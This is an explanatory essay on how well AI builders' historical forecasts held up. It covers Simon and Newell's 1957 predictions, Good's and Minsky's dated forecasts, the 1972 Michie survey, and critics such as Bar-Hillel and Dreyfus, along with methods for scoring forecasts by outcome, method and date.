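# AI builders' forecasts of their own field: which held and which failed

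## How a forecast about AI can be checked

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems have made public forecasts about their field since its first years, with very uneven results. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted in a November 1957 lecture, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, according to *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a Conversable Economist blog post on the lecture.

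About six decades after Simon spoke, a few researchers correctly predicted that programs trained on text would keep improving if their builders made them larger and trained them on more text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed, attributes the past decade's advances largely to larger training runs.

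Credentials do not explain the difference. Simon and Newell shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, in 1975, and Simon won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. It is harder to say whether a listener could have told at the time which forecast to trust, and the answer depends on exactly what each person claimed.

### The systems that the forecasts describe

Symbolic AI, in which programs reason by applying hand-written rules to symbols, dominated the field from the 1950s to the 1980s. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives the example of SHRDLU, a program of the early 1970s whose vocabulary included "red", "block" and "pick up". When told to pick up a big red block, it responded with a suitable action. But a programmer had supplied the words and the rules for using them, and the program could not apply them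 in a more general setting.

A neural network gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules that people write. It consists of many simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. When the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that kind of mistake smaller. The weights make up nearly all of a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. Deep learning means training networks with many layers of units. In a network that processes images, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, the first layers might learn to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers might combine these into faces or objects.

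Builders train current language models in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage, the model learns to predict text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Most such models are autoregressive, which means that they produce output one token (often a word or part of one) at a time, with each token depending on those before it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Scaling means enlarging the model, its data and its training compute while changing the method little.

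After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly through reinforcement learning, in which they reward it for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. The reward may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. According to Bengio and colleagues, since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from this later training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. So "scaling will work" can mean different things depending on when somebody said it and which kind of scaling they meant.

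Human-level AI is a system that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people do. The term is imprecise. A forecaster who used it may have meant a machine that can converse competently, one that can pass professional examinations, or one that can replace an office worker for a month.

### Outcome, method and date

A forecast about AI can contain up to three claims: an outcome claim about what machines will do, a method claim about the technique that will get them there, and a date claim about when. People tend to make all three in one sentence and then mistakenly argue about the sentence as a whole, even though some of its claims can be right while others are wrong.

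Suppose a researcher predicted in 1985 that by 1995 a program built on pronunciation rules would transcribe telephone calls as accurately as a trained typist. If a program reached that accuracy only in 2015, and it was a neural network trained on recorded calls, the researcher was right about the outcome, wrong about the method, and twenty years too early on the date. A colleague who had predicted the same outcome for 1995, but from neural networks, would have been right about both the outcome and the method and wrong about the date by the same twenty years.

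Which of them was the better forecaster depends on who was relying on the forecasts. A student choosing what to study in 1985 should have followed the colleague's forecast, but a telephone company that stopped training typists because of either forecast would have regretted it.

Dates also need separate treatment because forecasters have been bad at them. Armstrong and colleagues analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline for its arrival. Over a third of the timelines put the arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Predictions whose date had already passed showed the same pattern as the rest. When dates beyond 2100 are excluded, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts', so experts disagreed with each other about as much as non-experts did. The database covers published predictions,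 and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that experts who publish them may differ from the mainstream of their fields. A forecaster's authority on what is possible should therefore not carry over to when it will happen, though none of this counts against the outcome claims.

A check should also cover the forecast's date, even if the predicted event eventually happens. A computer did become the strongest chess player in the world, so the 1957 forecast was right about the outcome. But calling it correct but early understates the error, because the date would have misled anyone who relied on it to make a decision in 1958.

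### Trend extrapolation and mechanistic argument

Forecasters also differ in how they reach their conclusions. Trend extrapolation means continuing a measured curve without a full account of why it holds. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Armstrong and colleagues call it a highly successful "non-causal model". A mechanistic argument starts from how a method works and what it can or cannot do. For example, someone might argue that no team can write down rules for all the ways people actually speak, so a program that depends on such rules will fail outside the laboratory.

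The curve behind the bet on scale is called a scaling law. In its basic form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents it, a model's prediction error $L$ falls as some resource $C$ grows:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ can be the number of parameters, the amount of data or the training compute. $L_{\infty}$ is a floor below which the error does not fall, $A$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the error above that floor shrinks as $C$ grows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, established power laws of this kind for autoregressive language models. The exponent $\alpha$ is often small. If it is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute removes about 11 per cent of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes about a million times the compute. A forecaster who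 trusts the formula can use it to predict the error of a model that nobody has trained yet.

*From Approximation to Emergence* treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem, because the slope can differ between experimental regimes. The fitted curve doesn't indicate where it will stop holding. The formula also gives only prediction error, which is not what most people want to know about. Going from a lower error to "this model will write working software" takes a further judgement. Forecasts based on Moore's law need a similar judgement. An expert might use the law to find the year when computers will be powerful enough for AI, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that the year still depends on the expert's opinion of how much power is enough. Many forecasts that look like extrapolation depend on a mechanistic claim of this sort, which is usually weaker than the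 extrapolation itself.

### What a check requires

To check a forecast fairly, one needs:

- the original wording, from a document of the time;
- the date on which the forecaster wrote or said it;
- the deadline, if there was one;
- the reason that the forecaster gave;
- the result, preferably from somebody other than the forecaster;
- the verdict: refuted, borne out or still open.

The reason for insisting on original documents is hindsight bias. People who know how things turned out find it hard to believe that they could have gone otherwise. Armstrong and colleagues note that people also edit their own memories, so that they recall having been right when they were wrong. They therefore judge only the prediction as written and ignore the author's later clarifications. Accepting clarifications would let forecasters change their forecasts after the event, though ignoring them can seem harsh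 on someone who merely expressed themselves badly in an interview.

Sometimes a forecast states no testable claim, and the checker has to extract one. An honest checker looks for the most reasonable testable version, without overstating a claim they dislike or understating one they favour. The testable version may claim much less than the argument first seemed to. For example, Armstrong and colleagues discuss a proof by Bruce Edmonds that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. The proof still allows for a program that outperforms any human in any situation a human would ever meet, so it rules out almost nothing a forecaster might care about, even though it seems to rule out AI altogether.

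The reason given for a forecast matters because a forecast can come true by luck. If the colleague in the invented example had backed neural networks because the department had just bought one, the success would not be evidence that the colleague's next forecast would be right. It is also worth recording when a forecast comes true but the stated reason proves wrong.

If a deadline passes without the predicted event, the forecast was wrong about the date. A forecast that machines will someday do something, with no deadline, can be confirmed but never refuted, because there is always more time. A single success would refute a forecast that they will never do it, but no number of failures can confirm it. Conditional forecasts ("if we train a large enough network, it will do X") cannot be tested until somebody meets the condition, which may take decades if the condition is expensive.

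Even with all this in place, the result depends partly on who grades the forecast. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published a book of dated predictions in 1999, and Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers grade those for 2009. They split the predictions into 172 statements and gave each of nine volunteers a randomly ordered list. The volunteers returned 531 assessments. They rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. Their instructions were to accept anything that had come true by 2011, so the grading was, if anything, generous on dates. A separate group of volunteers, working without randomisation, was stricter, rating 57 per cent false or weakly false. Kurzweil's own count was 102 correct out of 108.

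### Why vague wording defeats scoring

The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed past forecasting exercises for the foundation and commissioned a further study of old forecasts when the existing studies disappointed him. His main finding was that we can learn little of value from these past exercises, and the first problem is how people phrased their predictions.

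Some of the forecasts in Muehlhauser's collection are easy to check, and others are too vague. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone with the measurement can check. A 1964 forecast was that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well only on intelligence tests, or if it beat people at chess. If chess is enough, the forecast came true three years early. If the machine needs general intelligence, the forecast failed. The wording supports both readings, and the facts about the year 2000 can't decide between them, because nobody disputes those facts. Another 1964 forecast was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether it came true may depend on whether "wide" means thousands,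 millions or billions of people.

A vague forecast can still be scored if it is true on every reasonable reading, or false on every one. If it is true on some readings and false on others, it has to stay open, however many years have gone by. Forecasters could avoid this by naming a judge in advance to rule on unclear cases, but Muehlhauser thinks this is often too expensive. Wording a forecast well takes skill and effort even without a judge.

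Even a precisely worded forecast is hard to judge without a probability, and the forecasters in these exercises seldom gave one. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good record if they claimed 50 per cent confidence in each, but a very poor one if they claimed 90 per cent. Words like "likely" are no substitute for a number, because people use them for very different degrees of confidence.

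The difficulty of a forecast is also hard to judge. Anyone can be right by predicting easy things, so a score means little without a baseline, such as a continuation of the previous trend or a poll of educated people taken at the time. Muehlhauser found that such baselines were often unavailable. This is a serious problem for AI forecasts. For example, a 2021 forecast that language models would be better in 2023 was correct, but anyone extending the existing trend would have predicted the same thing.

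He also doubted that the forecasters had much reason to try hard, because often nobody had planned to check their forecasts later. When one forecaster did beat another, the studies could rarely show why, because hardly any were designed to separate the effect of a forecaster's method from other differences between forecasters.

The closest thing to a proper test that Muehlhauser found was the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on political experts. Tetlock gave them questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, shrink or stay the same, so he could compare their scores with random guessing. Some questions were about events ten or even twenty-five years away. When Tetlock published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had reached their target dates.

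## The founders of symbolic AI and human-level machines, 1957 to 1973

Some of the founders of AI attached deadlines to their forecasts, so a checker can do more with them than with most predictions of that age. Simon read out the best-known set on 14 November 1957 in Pittsburgh, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. Simon and Newell had written the lecture together. They predicted that within ten years:

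- a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music in which critics found considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or descriptions of how such programs behave.

They also expected machines to handle, in a "visible future", the whole range of problems that human minds have tackled. That is a forecast of human-level AI, but it has no date.

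### The evidence for the 1957 predictions

Simon's audience used mathematics to plan operations such as factory schedules. He told them that their methods worked only on well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure. Most executive decisions are not like that. In the extracts that Conversable Economist reprints, Simon's example is an executive drafting a sick-leave policy, who is looking for words, not numbers. Simon and Newell thought they had begun to understand how people solve such ill-structured problems. People use heuristics, rules of thumb that suggest what to try next without guaranteeing a solution, and programmers can give these to computers too.

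Simon warned that examples of successful heuristic programs were "still very few". One program had learned to distinguish the letter O from the letter A. Another designed small electric motors to customers' specifications. A third played fairly good checkers, and several others played chess at a rudimentary level. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music, and someone whose judgement Simon trusted had told him it was aesthetically interesting.

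The program Simon described at most length was the Logic Theorist, which he wrote with Newell and the programmer J. C. Shaw. It searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems. It found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*.

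In 1958 the three men explained how they got from these programs to the predictions. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), quotes them as writing, about the theorem and the music, that "only moderate extrapolation is required from the capacities of programs already in existence". They were extrapolating from a handful of programs, all a few years old, and a strong impression that the work was going fast, because nobody had a measured curve to use.

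### How the four predictions turned out

The chess prediction missed its November 1967 deadline by thirty years. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program played legal but poor chess, and a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in its last official game, in October 1960. Writing two years before the deadline, Dreyfus could find no program that played even amateur chess.

The theorem prediction failed as well. One reviewer had praised a geometry program for its proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. He believed the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found that Pappus had given it around AD 300. The prediction arguably came true in 1996, when a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem unsolved since the 1930s. But a person had stated the conjecture, so the program proved the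 theorem without discovering it.

The music prediction is too vague to score fairly as a success or failure by any date. Simon and Newell did not say how many critics had to approve, or whether the critics would know that a computer had written the piece. Someone determined to pass the prediction could nearly have done so in 1957 by relying on the competent judge Simon cited.

The psychology prediction was false in 1967, because it was about most theories in psychology and most of them had nothing to do with programs. Psychologists were producing more theories that described the mind as processing information, but even if all of these are counted generously, they were not the majority.

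Simon and Newell got at least two outcomes right, decades late. Their claim about method also looks weak, and there was reason to doubt it early on. The Logic Theorist's 38 proofs were supposed to show that heuristics could reproduce human insight, but the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved all 52 of the *Principia* theorems in less than five minutes and, as Dreyfus points out, did not use heuristics. Wang's result suggests that a well-chosen mechanical procedure was better at this kind of logic, in which case the Logic Theorist's proofs were not much evidence about insight.

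The mathematician Richard Bellman objected straight away in a letter to the journal that had printed the lecture. According to Simon and Newell's reply, *Letter to the Editor* (1958), he complained that the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. They answered each charge in turn.

### Other dated forecasts by the founders

Two years before the Pittsburgh lecture, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues wrote *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), which requested funding for ten people to study AI for two months. They started from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They thought a carefully selected group could make a "significant advance" in one summer on at least one of several problems, including language, abstraction and self-improvement.

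The 1956 Dartmouth summer project did not go to plan, even though its proposal had not promised a thinking machine by September. John McCarthy, who had the idea for it, recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that the Rockefeller Foundation gave half of the $15,000 he had asked for. Some people never came, most of the others came for short periods that did not all overlap, and there was "no real joint work". He could recall a few direct results, including Minsky's suggestion that a program proving geometry theorems could use a figure to guide its reasoning. McCarthy still thought the meeting mattered, mainly because it gave the field its name.

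Herbert Gelernter of IBM built the geometry program that grew out of Minsky's suggestion, and it was working by 1959. In 1960 he predicted that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, and said that hardly any expert would now dispute this. His reason was that three years earlier most people had doubted that the geometry machine would exist by 1960. The theorems had not appeared by 1963, and Dreyfus calls this the first prediction short-range enough to have been "totally discredited" by the time he wrote. The doubters' mistake about geometry was a reason to discount their opinion on number theory, but not a reason to think number theory was easy. Number theory also has no diagrams to look at, so at least the part of the program's success that depended on them could not carry over.

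The best guide to most of the remaining forecasts is Muehlhauser (2016), an earlier study for the same foundation, in which he tracked down the original sources of many published AI predictions. For McCarthy's ten-year goal, he cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. If so, McCarthy was badly wrong. But Moravec was writing 25 years later, and a goal is not quite a forecast, so his account should count for less than forecasts printed at the time.

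In 1961, aged 33, Marvin Minsky wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". This had not happened when he died in 2016, but he had written only that it "may", so he was not wrong. At a panel discussion the same year, he said it was possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704 could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas given only more memory. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than that machine. Minsky and the other Dartmouth proposers had earlier written that the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of computers, rather than the computers' capacity.

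By 1967 Minsky had stopped qualifying his forecast with "may". He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the reach of machines, and that researchers would have substantially solved the problem of creating AI. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. The forecast failed because, although Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, no machine of the time could hold a conversation or do the work of an office clerk.

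The mathematician I. J. Good was more careful about dates than any of them. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided that anyone managed it within a century, which he thought more likely than not. People could then set the machine to designing a better one, and he expected an "explosion" in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology. He returned to the question several times:

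| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1979 (range 1972 to 1989) |
| 1962 | A machine that people could educate and ask to design its own successor | 1978 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity | More probably than not within the twentieth century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

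In 1962 Good also estimated the cost at $10^{8.7 \pm 1.0}$ dollars, which is about 500 million, with a range from 50 million to 5 billion. He stated his uncertainty and revised his forecasts over the years, but they still failed. Between 1962 and 1970 his central date moved sixteen years later, so the expected wait grew by eight years. His last and widest range ended in 2004 without such a machine. The ranges show how uncertain he felt, but he had no way to know whether they were wide enough.

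### Two famous quotations

In 1960 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". The prediction is often quoted, but its context is less well known. Simon was discussing which jobs people would still hold in 1980, and he used the economic doctrine of comparative advantage, under which work goes to whoever has the greatest *relative* advantage at it. Even if machines are better than people at everything, people keep the jobs in which the machines' lead is smallest. Simon thought that these would include operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services.

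Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't clear whether Simon meant human-level AI. The context shows that, contrary to the popular picture, Simon didn't expect machines to take every job. It is a weaker defence of the forecast itself, because Simon separated what machines would be able to do "technologically" from what would happen "economically", and comparative advantage affects only the second. Taken literally, the technological claim was a forecast for 1980, and it was wrong. His guess about which work would resist automation longest has held up much better.

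Minsky probably never made the forecast most often quoted as his. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare and grease a car, and that it would reach genius level a few months later.

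Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997 he called it "made up". His denial alone is weak evidence, because the quotation embarrassed him, but other evidence supports him. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that the team had never shown Darrach the robot working. Darrach also misspelled Shakey's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

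Minsky's actual expectations in 1970 are harder to establish. He later said he had agreed with McCarthy's estimate of four to four hundred years, but the earliest record of this that Muehlhauser found is from 1981. A fair account should leave out the *Life* quotation and keep Minsky's 1967 forecast, which he wrote himself and which was wrong by enough to count as a failure.

### Why success on puzzles did not lead further

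The founders had working programs to support their forecasts. Their mistake was extrapolating from those programs to general intelligence, which a writer in *Fortune* in 1982 called the "first-step fallacy".

The problems that early AI programs solved were small. After the Logic Theorist, Newell, Shaw and Simon built the General Problem Solver, which compared the current situation with the goal and looked for an action that would reduce the difference. It solved the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which three of each must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The left bank can have zero to three missionaries and zero to three cannibals, and the boat can be on either side. That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 arrangements, some of which the rules forbid, so few that a program with no insight can solve the puzzle by trying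 everything.

Trying everything stops working very quickly as problems grow. Suppose that a program has $b$ choices at each move and looks $d$ moves ahead. The number of sequences it has to consider is

$$N = b^{d}$$

A game with three choices at each move has 59,049 possible sequences of ten moves. A computer that checks a thousand sequences a second needs about a minute to check them all. Chess offers roughly thirty choices at a typical move, so looking ten moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, means checking about $5.9 \times 10^{14}$ sequences. The same program on the same computer would need almost 19,000 years.

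Researchers call this growth combinatorial explosion, and faster hardware does little to overcome it. Solving the formula for depth gives $d = \log N / \log b$. If $b$ is 30, a computer a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further ahead in the same time.

The founders knew about this problem. McCarthy and colleagues had written in 1955 that trying all possible answers in order is inefficient, and heuristics were meant to avoid doing so. Suppose good rules of thumb let the chess program ignore all but five of its thirty choices. Searching ten moves ahead then involves fewer than ten million sequences and takes less than three hours. An improvement that large would understandably make the people who achieved it optimistic, but searching twenty moves ahead would still take about 3,000 years. The heuristic lets the program search further without removing the limit, and it must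 never discard the only winning move. Chess heuristics also don't help prove theorems, so each new field needs its own. An overview published by Taylor & Francis attributes the General Problem Solver's failure to scale up from simple problems to combinatorial explosion.

Many early researchers believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have understood the core of human thought. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, remarked in 1983 that somebody might have noticed that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and many brilliant people play mediocre chess. In 1997 a machine became the best chess player in the world and still could not do anything else. So even if Simon and Newell's first prediction had come true on time, people in 1967 would have learned very little from it about when to expect human-level AI.

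Armstrong and colleagues suggest a more general version of this mistake. Things people do easily, such as chatting or recognising a friend, are often harder for computers than things people find difficult, such as algebra and chess, and can take far more computation. But computers of the 1950s were already doing mathematics that only highly trained people could do, so it was natural to assume that they would soon do the easy things too.

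The last difficulty is knowledge that nobody writes down. Unlike a puzzle, an ordinary situation does not come with all its rules. To translate "Anna took the cake out of the tin and washed it" into German, a translator has to know what "it" refers to, because the pronoun for a cake differs from the pronoun for a tin. Any reader knows that people wash tins and not cakes, but this is not in the dictionary or the grammar, and a program that works by hand-written rules will lack it unless a programmer thought to put it in. There are a great many such facts, and adding them also makes the search problem worse, because each one gives the program more possible inferences to try at each step.

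Machine translation was the first area to fall short of early expectations. Researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and only a few problems seemed to remain. Over the next ten years, five American government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one. The government then cancelled the funding.

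Armstrong and colleagues think the founders behind the Dartmouth conjecture understood certain concepts informally, managed to formalize part of that understanding, and so believed they could formalize all of it. That seems right, and it also applies to the forecasts that followed. The founders had captured the part that was easy to write down, which made it a poor sample for judging the rest.

### What other computer scientists expected

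It would be easy to conclude that the whole field shared these hopes. The best evidence against this is a poll from 1972. Donald Michie, in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. Asked when there would be computing systems with adult human-level intelligence, 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said later than that. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

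The median answer was fifty years, or 2022, according to AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*. No system of 2022 could do the full range of adult intellectual work, so only the largest of the three groups gave an answer that has not yet failed. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie gave hardly any details of the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were.

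The survey's date is a more serious problem, because by 1972 the chess deadline had passed and the translation funding had gone, so some of the 42 per cent may have been optimists in 1960. Muehlhauser found no earlier survey, but he did find that the vast majority of early publications in the field do not discuss how soon human-level AI would come. He suggests that those who doubted it had less reason to write about it. Some published forecasts were moderate. In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. He expected people and computers to work in partnership for about 15 years before that, and added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

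The famous forecasts came from a few prominent people, and it is doubtful that most of their colleagues agreed even at the time. The episode is good evidence that leading builders can be wrong by decades about their own field, but much weaker evidence that AI researchers as a group always expect too much.

### The Lighthill report and the loss of confidence

The chairman of the Science Research Council, which funded most university research in Britain, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an independent opinion of AI. In the *Lighthill Report* (1972), he described his task as setting out how AI looked to a lay person who had spent two months reading the literature. One of his main criticisms was that researchers had not dealt with combinatorial explosion. The council published the report in 1973, and the British government used it as the basis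 for ending support for AI research in all but two universities.

McCarthy reviewed the report the same year in *Artificial Intelligence* (1973) and disputed how Lighthill had divided the field. In a May 1973 memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that machines could ultimately be made capable of any intellectual task that humans can do. He was predicting the same outcome as the forecasts of the 1950s, but without a deadline.

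American funding tightened too, although historians disagree about how much. Some date the first "AI winter" from about 1973, when the defence research agency DARPA cut its spending on AI. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher and historian of the field, calls the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications continued to attract funding. Danny Hillis found MIT's AI laboratory growing explosively when he first visited in 1974. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems "were looking more difficult", and methods that had worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work in larger ones.

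Muehlhauser's sources all suggest that by the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to see how hard human-level AI would be and had become wary of predicting it. One collection of published forecasts includes only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992. In 1977, McCarthy told a reporter that the work still needed conceptual breakthroughs: "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". He estimated it would take between five and 500 years.

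## Researchers and critics who doubted the early forecasts

Richard Bellman opened his 1958 attack on Simon and Newell's predictions, *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, by joking that anyone who wanted honour as a prophet in their own time should follow the "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. Following it would protect a forecaster's reputation, because a prediction of success with no deadline is hard to prove wrong, while one working machine can disprove a claim that it was impossible. Several people who knew the subject well still put their doubts on record in the next few years.

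### Shannon and Pierce in 1961

Claude Shannon founded information theory, the mathematical study of communication, and was one of four people who proposed the Dartmouth summer project. At a 1961 panel discussion quoted by Muehlhauser, he distinguished what computers could do in principle from what anyone knew how to make them do. A computer can imitate any machine that someone can describe exactly, so it could in principle imitate a brain. But the imitation might be extremely slow, and nobody could come close to describing a brain in enough detail.

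Shannon then compared how computers and brains actually worked. One wrong connection will usually make a computer malfunction, but a brain keeps working with many faulty parts. Computers of the time did one small operation after another, whereas a large fraction of the brain's neurons are active at once. Shannon concluded that pattern recognition and translation might need "a different type of computer than any we have today". In such a machine, only groups of components would have simple jobs that one could describe.

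That describes neural networks fairly well, because single weights seldom have an identifiable job. But neural networks run on digital computers, so the difference Shannon expected turned out to be mostly in the program. He was partly right about the hardware, since the chips that now train large networks carry out many operations at once.

In 1963 he wrote that the brain had some ten billion neurons (the modern figure is 86 billion), while the simulated neural networks of the day had a few thousand at most, and that nobody would know how to connect ten billion parts even if they had them. He called the research important but did not expect "spectacular results within the next decade or two" unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology. The forecast held, but the later success of deep networks did not come from neurophysiology. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, attributes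 it to huge datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods.

Shannon was not always so careful with dates. Mitchell also quotes him in 1961 confidently expecting something close to the robot of science fiction to come out of a laboratory within 10 or 15 years. Nothing like it had appeared by 1976. Muehlhauser credits Shannon with reasonable expectations about the pace of progress, which seems too generous given that quotation. Shannon's account of the obstacles was excellent, but he still underestimated how long people would take to overcome them.

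John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, spoke at the same discussion. He admitted that he was no expert on computers, but he thought they were good at long numerical calculations and clumsy at recognising patterns or exercising judgement. McCarthy agreed that this was true of present applications but objected that Pierce's picture was static and based on practices that were in some cases already obsolete. Minsky added that the IBM 704 was now solving problems about ten times as difficult as those it had solved two years before. He was willing to bet that, properly programmed, it could read printed letters faster than a person.

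Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" He said that people enjoy talking about future things that nobody can prove will not happen. McCarthy had a point, since a description of today's machines is not a forecast. But neither he nor Minsky answered the question about time, and Pierce could see that without knowing how to program a computer.

### Bar-Hillel and machine translation

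The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had worked on machine translation before he published a review of the field in 1960. In passages quoted by Dreyfus, he wrote that the field solved a lot of problems quite easily in its first years, and many researchers came to feel that a working system was close. But in his view the solved problems were "just the simplest ones", and the few that remained were very hard.

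This explains why early progress misleads even people who watch it closely and honestly. Suppose a team solves 90 of its 100 known problems in two years, putting off the ones that nobody knew how to start. At that rate it would finish in less than three more months, but the rate is almost useless for predicting how long the last ten will take.

Bar-Hillel illustrated the difficulty of machine translation with a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." The word "pen" could mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Readers pick the enclosure without noticing the choice, because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could do the same. He thought that giving a computer a universal encyclopedia was "utterly chimerical", because the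 number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. He concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, and not only in the near future.

Bar-Hillel also made a narrower claim, that machines would never translate consistently well unless their programs enabled them to learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word". His broader claim was wrong, since language models now handle sentences like the one about the pen. The narrower claim has held up and, on its own, would have been one of the best forecasts of the period. Language models learn from examples, and nobody had to type in the sizes of toy boxes because the relevant regularities were in the text.

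Anthony Oettinger, who worked on machine translation himself, reached a similar view of its near future. He had produced the first mechanical dictionary in 1954 and had good reason to hope that it would lead to further progress. But by 1963 he thought the outlook for high-quality, fully automatic translation was grim. The Harvard Computation Laboratory dropped its work on Russian and concentrated on English syntax.

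Pierce later chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), whose 1966 report ended American government funding for machine translation. The report found no *immediate* prospect of useful machine translation, which was a much weaker claim than Bar-Hillel's "altogether", and it was correct. Far fewer people worked on the problem after the funding ended, so it is harder to say how long it would otherwise have taken to solve.

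Sceptics were not reliably better than optimists at predicting dates. Bar-Hillel collected failed predictions, including Edwin Reifler's 1957 claim that a device would read a whole page at a glance in about two years. But he then passed on what he considered the best estimates, that a reliable and versatile print reader was five years away. In 1965 Dreyfus pointed out that the five years had passed without such a machine.

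Mitchell credits Bar-Hillel with the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that any improvement in today's programs counts as progress towards human-level AI. Dreyfus criticized this assumption in 1965, in response to two AI researchers who had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". He wrote that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flying to the moon.

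### Dreyfus's argument of 1965

Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote his critique for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He began by observing that work on game playing, problem solving and translation had succeeded early on simple tasks and then brought diminishing returns, while pattern recognition had lacked even the early success. He measured the failures against what researchers in the field had expected, and took some of his best evidence from them. In 1962, for example, Newell had admitted that most of the problems of organising the General Problem Solver and similar programs were still "unsolved to some extent".

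Dreyfus noticed the pattern and tried to explain it by naming three things that people do and the programs did not.

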